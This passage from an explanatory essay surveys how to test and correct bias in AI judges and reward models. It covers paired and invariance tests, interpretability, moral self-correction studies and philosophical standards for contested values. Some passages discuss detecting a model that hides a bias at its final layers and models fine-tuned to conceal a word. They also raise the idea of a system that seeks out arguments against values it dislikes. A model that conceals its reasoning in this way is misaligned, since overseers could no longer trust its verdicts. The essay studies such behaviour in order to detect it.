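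### Combining behavioural and internal evidence

Descriptions of a judge's activations can suggest influences on its verdicts that nobody had proposed, and the paired test can then measure whether those influences change any verdicts. If the descriptions of a loan judge's activations repeatedly mention the applicant's neighbourhood, a developer can rewrite applications with different addresses and count how many verdicts change. A false description then wastes some computation but doesn't lead to a false conclusion.

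The paired test is necessary because a model can represent something without using it. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, as it completed sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". He found features in the activations that responded strongly when a particular name was the right answer. Switching off one of them weakened the model's preference for that name, but with fifteen switched off it still answered 98% of the prompts correctly. The features that responded most selectively tended to have less effect on the answer (a correlation of −0.56). This is a single-author study of a tiny model on one task, so the numbers may not carry over to other models or tasks. But a judge has to represent an applicant's religion just to read the application, so finding "religion" in its activations would not show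 that religion affected its decision.

Developers can also compare a judge before and after training. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted a model's activations from those of its fine-tuned version on the same prompt and had the verbaliser describe the difference. For most of the models that had learned to hide a word, the descriptions included that word. The method was worse than the best existing tools at detecting harmful fine-tuning. On a corrected judge, it might reveal a side effect, such as a new suspicion of any application that mentions religion. A paired test could then confirm the side effect.

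### Testing whether a correction reached the cause

Suppose a developer trains the loan judge until religion no longer changes its approvals. The developer can first run a new paired test with wordings that were not used in training, including indirect ones such as volunteering at a temple. Equal numbers of flips in both directions would show that the correction covers more than a few phrases, but not how the correction works. The judge might still be biased towards one group and cancel that bias just before it answers.

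Three further experiments could help to tell prevention, revision and suppression apart:

- **Measure outputs that the training did not target.** The developer could look at the probability of approval, the suggested interest rate or the tone of the letter to the applicant. If religion still shifts these, the training has corrected the verdict but left an influence behind.
- **Interrupt the reasoning.** The developer could stop the chain of thought at different points and ask for an immediate decision. If early decisions depend on religion and later ones don't, the judge is revising. If the effect never appears, prevention is more likely.
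- **Undo the training in the last layers only.** If the effect of religion returns, the correction depended on those layers, which would suggest that the judge was hiding its lean at the final step. The experiments on Gemma's distress used a related comparison of early and late layers.

The developer could test the cause more closely by changing the activations directly. Before the correction, they could copy the activations for the sentence about religion from one version of an application into the other and measure how much the probability of approval changes. If the correction reached the cause, the same swap should change the probability much less afterwards, even if the developer undoes the training in the last layers. Swapping the activations for the applicant's income should still change the probability as much as before. If it doesn't, the judge might have become less sensitive to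 everything in the application.

None of these studies ran the full set of experiments on a judge. Munigety's results suggest that the experiments would need repeating on differently worded applications. When he rephrased his prompts, the features still responded to the same names, but switching them off changed the answers much less.

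## What if there is no right answer to correct towards?

The tests on the loan judge were based on the premise that religion should not affect a loan. People agree much less about whether a friend was wrong to break a promise, which of two poems is better, or whether a city should repair its schools before its bridges. These questions have no reference answers, so it is less clear what a distorted judgement would depart from.

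Invariance tests hold up best when there is no right answer. A judge that prefers whichever poem comes first is distorted, whatever makes a poem good, and swapping the order reveals this. But a judge that always prefers rhyme would pass that test, which can't show whether rhyme deserves the preference. Human labels still show how a verdict compares with people's opinions, though disagreeing with most readers about a poem isn't an error in itself. When a city has said how much it values safety and education, those priorities provide something close to a right answer for its own decisions.

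### What invariance can show about moral verdicts

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was at fault. A model rewrote each dilemma in several ways that were meant to preserve the conflict, and four other models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave verdicts. Trivial edits, such as a change in the weather, flipped 7.5% of the verdicts, which is mostly within the models' ordinary inconsistency. Retelling the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon, flipped 24.3%. The instructions mattered even more. Verdicts under differently structured instructions agreed only 67.6% of the time.

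These results are good evidence of distortion if the point of view is morally irrelevant, but a flip doesn't show which verdict was better. Deciding what is irrelevant can also be a moral question. One edit added a line such as "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", and the models then blamed the narrator more. The study treats this as a persuasion cue, but many people would think a repeated offence deserves more blame.

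A model can also become more consistent without judging better. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma model to argue about 156 dilemmas from classic novels. A logic solver had confirmed that each dilemma involved two duties that nobody could fulfil together. The model wrote eight arguments at a time and compared them in pairs, and its own preferences served as the reward.

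After training, the model changed 6.6% of its verdicts on ambiguous moral scenarios when the order of the options was reversed, down from 14.3%. But when the researchers presented everyday conflicts from each side, it still agreed with whoever was telling the story about as often as before (44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before training). Its accuracy at matching fables with their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. It also argued more decisively, using "must" and "should" much more often. Agreeing with both narrators is also a failure of invariance, which the order test alone did not detect.

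### Asking a model to be less biased

*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023) made moral self-correction a research topic, and it had the same difficulty with standards. In three experiments, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues told Anthropic models of up to 175 billion parameters to avoid bias, without defining it, and measured the effect.

The questions in the first test had correct answers. A typical question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a cab and asks which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The text doesn't include that information, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. Instructing the largest model to avoid stereotypes lowered its bias score by about 43%. Asking it to reason first about how to avoid them lowered the score by about 84%.

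In the second experiment, the models filled in a pronoun for a nurse or another worker. When told to avoid stereotypes and to reason first, the largest model mostly chose "their". When given the real share of women in each occupation, it used "her" in about that proportion. Ganguli and colleagues take no position on which result is better.

In the third, a law professor asked the model whether to admit a student, and the researchers changed only the student's race. They told the model to ignore race, and tested it at different points in its training on human feedback. Early on, the largest model was 15 percentage points less likely to admit a Black student than a white one. After about 600 steps it treated them equally, and after 1,000 it was 10 points more likely to admit the Black student. Equal treatment is a natural target, but Ganguli and colleagues note that some decisions try to correct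 for historical injustice, where the law allows it. Someone has to choose the target, as someone had to decide that near-zero distress was right for Gemma.

Ganguli and colleagues found this ability only in models with at least 22 billion parameters, a threshold that *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes. Later work also questions how much moral understanding is involved. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) concludes that models are not morally sensitive and make poor use of outside feedback. In *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025) took cases where small models had avoided a stereotype and asked the models whether the text stereotyped a particular group. The models answered correctly in at most 67% of those cases, and because the question was yes-or-no,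 some correct answers could have been guesses.

*Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found that self-correction prompts shift a model's activations in much the same direction as steering does. Adding that shift directly could change behaviour more effectively than the prompt. An instruction to be moral may therefore push the model towards a certain kind of answer without making it identify what was wrong with the old one.

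### Why convergence is not improvement

If asking a model once to be less biased helps, a developer might repeat the request until the answers stop changing. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, tested this on several tasks by repeating a self-correction instruction within one conversation. Most of their analysis used Zephyr-7B, a small open model. Answers to multiple-choice questions usually settled after one round, and attempts to make a text less toxic settled within six rounds on average.

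The model's uncertainty also fell. For written answers, the researchers measured uncertainty by how much the meaning varied across repeated answers to the same question. They describe convergence as a desirable property, and it does make the procedure predictable.

The paper's control experiment shows that settled activations aren't evidence of improvement, because the instruction determined where they settled. Repeated *immoral* instructions also made the model's activations settle, but in a state more toxic than the one they started from. A single immoral instruction partway through a series of moral ones moved the activations towards toxicity at once.

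A simple model makes the point. Suppose each revision moves a score s a fixed fraction k of the way towards some target t:

sₙ₊₁ = sₙ + k(t − sₙ).

After n rounds, the remaining distance to t is (1 − k)ⁿ times the original. With k = 0.5, six rounds remove over 98% of it. This holds for every value of t, so we can't tell whether t is a good target from how quickly or smoothly the system converges.

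Lower uncertainty doesn't show that a model's judgements have improved either. If a model divides its verdicts 60–40 between two options, their entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, is 0.97 bits. If it later divides them 95–5, the entropy falls to 0.29 bits, regardless of which option it favours. Liu, Mao and colleagues did find that the model's confidence became a better guide to its performance over the rounds. This is more informative than lower uncertainty alone, but checking it requires an independent measure of how good the answers are, which contested judgements lack.

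Stopping at convergence can still be a sensible way to save computation. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026) does this, ending a loop of moral self-critique when the answer and the stated confidence stop changing, or after three rounds.

### Values that reward models inherit

A system can also acquire a target that nobody chose. Developers build a reward model by training an existing language model, its *base model*, on preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the base model's value biases remain after this training.

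Researchers asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had a reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. This gives a complete ranking, so the result doesn't depend on which answers a model produces or the researchers think of. They used 54 versions of the question, half of them about the worst thing. They then looked up the ranks of words from a published psychological word list. Some of the words, such as "success", concerned *agency*, meaning individual goals and achievement. Others, such as "love", concerned *communion*, meaning relationships with other people.

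Among ten leading reward models, those built on Meta's Llama consistently ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, while the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the models ranked words for the worst thing. In one pair from the same developer, trained on the same preferences, the Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom".

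Both the Gemma-based and the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring answers, but the gap was larger for the Gemma-based models. They averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that the base models gave to these words before any preference training. They then trained their own reward models on small versions of Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed with more preference data and had largely closed after roughly 100,000 comparisons. But reward models built on Qwen, which leaned even further towards communion than Gemma's, still differed from both the Llama and Gemma models after 100,000. A pair of reward models from another group had a large gap after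 more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because their training method deliberately preserved some of the base model's abilities.

One-word answers to sweeping questions are quite unlike the judgements that reward models usually make, and the training experiments used models with only 2 and 3 billion parameters. But the difference between the base models appeared in models with up to 70 billion parameters and generally grew with model size.

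### A distortion or a difference of values?

There is no answer key for whether love is greater than freedom. The formal definition of distortion doesn't settle the question either, because it concerns irrelevant features of the answer or the prompt, while the base model is part of the judge.

The answer depends on whose values the reward model is supposed to represent. If the people who supplied the preferences mostly value relationships above achievement, a reward model that ranks achievement higher misrepresents them, and its base model's influence is a distortion relative to their values. If their comparisons don't bear on the question, the base model has filled a gap, and two reward models that fill it differently simply have different values. Asking those people the same 54 questions would help to distinguish these cases. But even a reward model that matched them perfectly would only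 have inherited its values from them instead of from its base model.

### When the origin of a judgement counts against it

Some philosophers argue that where a judgement came from can be a reason to distrust it, even when nobody can check the judgement directly. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) illustrates this with an example adapted from Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that somebody gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

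A *debunking argument* applies this reasoning to values. Its premises are a causal claim, that some process shaped a judgement, and an epistemic claim, that the process does not track what would make the judgement correct. Its conclusion is that the judgement is unjustified. Dale and Saad discuss arguments in which the process is natural selection, which favoured values that helped our ancestors to reproduce, whether or not those values are true.

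The same reasoning applies to the reward models. Suppose a developer picks Llama because it performs well on benchmarks, and the resulting reward model prefers freedom to love. Benchmark performance has nothing to do with whether freedom or love is greater, so the model's preference gives the developer no reason to think that freedom is. But debunking that preference gives no reason to favour love either, so a developer who retrains the model towards communion needs a separate argument for doing so.

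Dale and Saad consider several ways to resist or limit such arguments:

- **They may prove too much.** If evolution undermines all our moral beliefs, it also undermines the ones we would use to choose better values. Rejecting the argument may then be more reasonable than giving up so many beliefs. *Local* arguments, which target particular values such as favouritism towards one's own species, are more plausible.
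- **They may leave room for correction.** Someone who learns that one value has a suspect origin can try to correct it using others that the argument doesn't touch. The most ambitious arguments deny that any such route exists.
- **Moral facts may depend on our attitudes.** Nobody debunks etiquette by tracing its history, because our attitudes settle what counts as polite. If morality is similar, an odd origin matters less. But Dale and Saad reply that such a view can still allow for mistakes. If morality is whatever we would accept after informed reflection, learning where a belief came from might be what leads us to drop it.
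- **Doubt is not disproof.** A debunking argument lowers confidence in a value, usually without reducing it to zero. One response is to keep acting on whichever moral theory still seems most likely. Another is to weigh the theories by their probability and by what each says is at stake, which requires a way to compare stakes across theories.

For a language model, the global version of the argument would undermine the model's self-critique along with its first verdict, because predicting text and pleasing raters need not track moral truth. The local version is more useful and fits well with invariance tests. An invariance test can show that a verdict depends on the order of the options, and almost everyone agrees that order doesn't track moral truth. It is harder to get people to agree that the culture of the data labellers doesn't track it either.

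Training a system to revise its values whenever it meets a debunking argument would be risky. Dale and Saad suggest that a system that learned to reject favouritism towards its own group might go on to reject the importance of friends and family. It might also seek out arguments against values it would prefer not to have. Dale and Saad think it safer for a system to revise too little than too much, provided that people can correct it later.

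One proposal is a "parliament" of AI systems with different outlooks, which acts only when most or all members agree. The simplest example uses three copies of one model, each given a different moral theory. Findings by Christian and colleagues suggest that these copies could still share a bias inherited from their base model, so a parliament built on several base models would test the idea better.

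### Majority opinion, stated principles or reflection

A developer who trains a judge on contested questions still needs something to train it towards.

**The human majority** is the easiest standard to apply because social scientists know how to measure preferences. People affected by a system also have a strong claim to a say in how it judges. For an assistant whose actions affect only its user, that user's preferences may be enough. The main difficulty is that majorities have supported serious wrongs. Someone also has to decide whose preferences to count, and counting can't settle that question. Dale and Saad give the example of a vote that leaves out animals or digital minds because of the voters' evolved bias.

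People can read **stated principles**, object to them and check whether a verdict follows from them, which is part of the appeal of *Constitutional AI*. Principles can also protect a minority from the majority. But they conflict, and they need interpretation. In each of the 156 dilemmas from novels, two duties conflict, so an unranked list of duties gives no verdict. In the admissions experiment, the same instruction to be fair accompanied a bias in one direction early in training and in the other direction later.

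**Coherence after reflection** means the judgements people would reach if they had full information and had resolved the conflicts among their beliefs. It has the best claim to be a standard of *correctness*, because it can correct both popular opinion and a badly written principle, and it can take debunking arguments into account. But nobody can carry out the full process, and people who start from different values might reach coherent but different conclusions.

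A model's simulated reflection is so far a poor substitute. The repeated instructions that Liu, Mao and colleagues used led to a stable state, but a different instruction led to a different stable state. A more demanding test would be to start the same model from opposing verdicts, give it the same facts and objections, and check whether it reaches the same conclusion. Different conclusions would mean that the starting verdict partly determined the result. A shared conclusion could still come from the base model, so the test would need to be repeated with models from other families.

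These standards will sometimes conflict. In the admissions case, a principle of equal treatment requires identical odds, while a majority might favour some correction for past injustice. A developer can train the judge to ignore the order of the options without settling that dispute. Training it towards either admissions policy means taking a side, and the developer should say so rather than describe the change as removing a bias.
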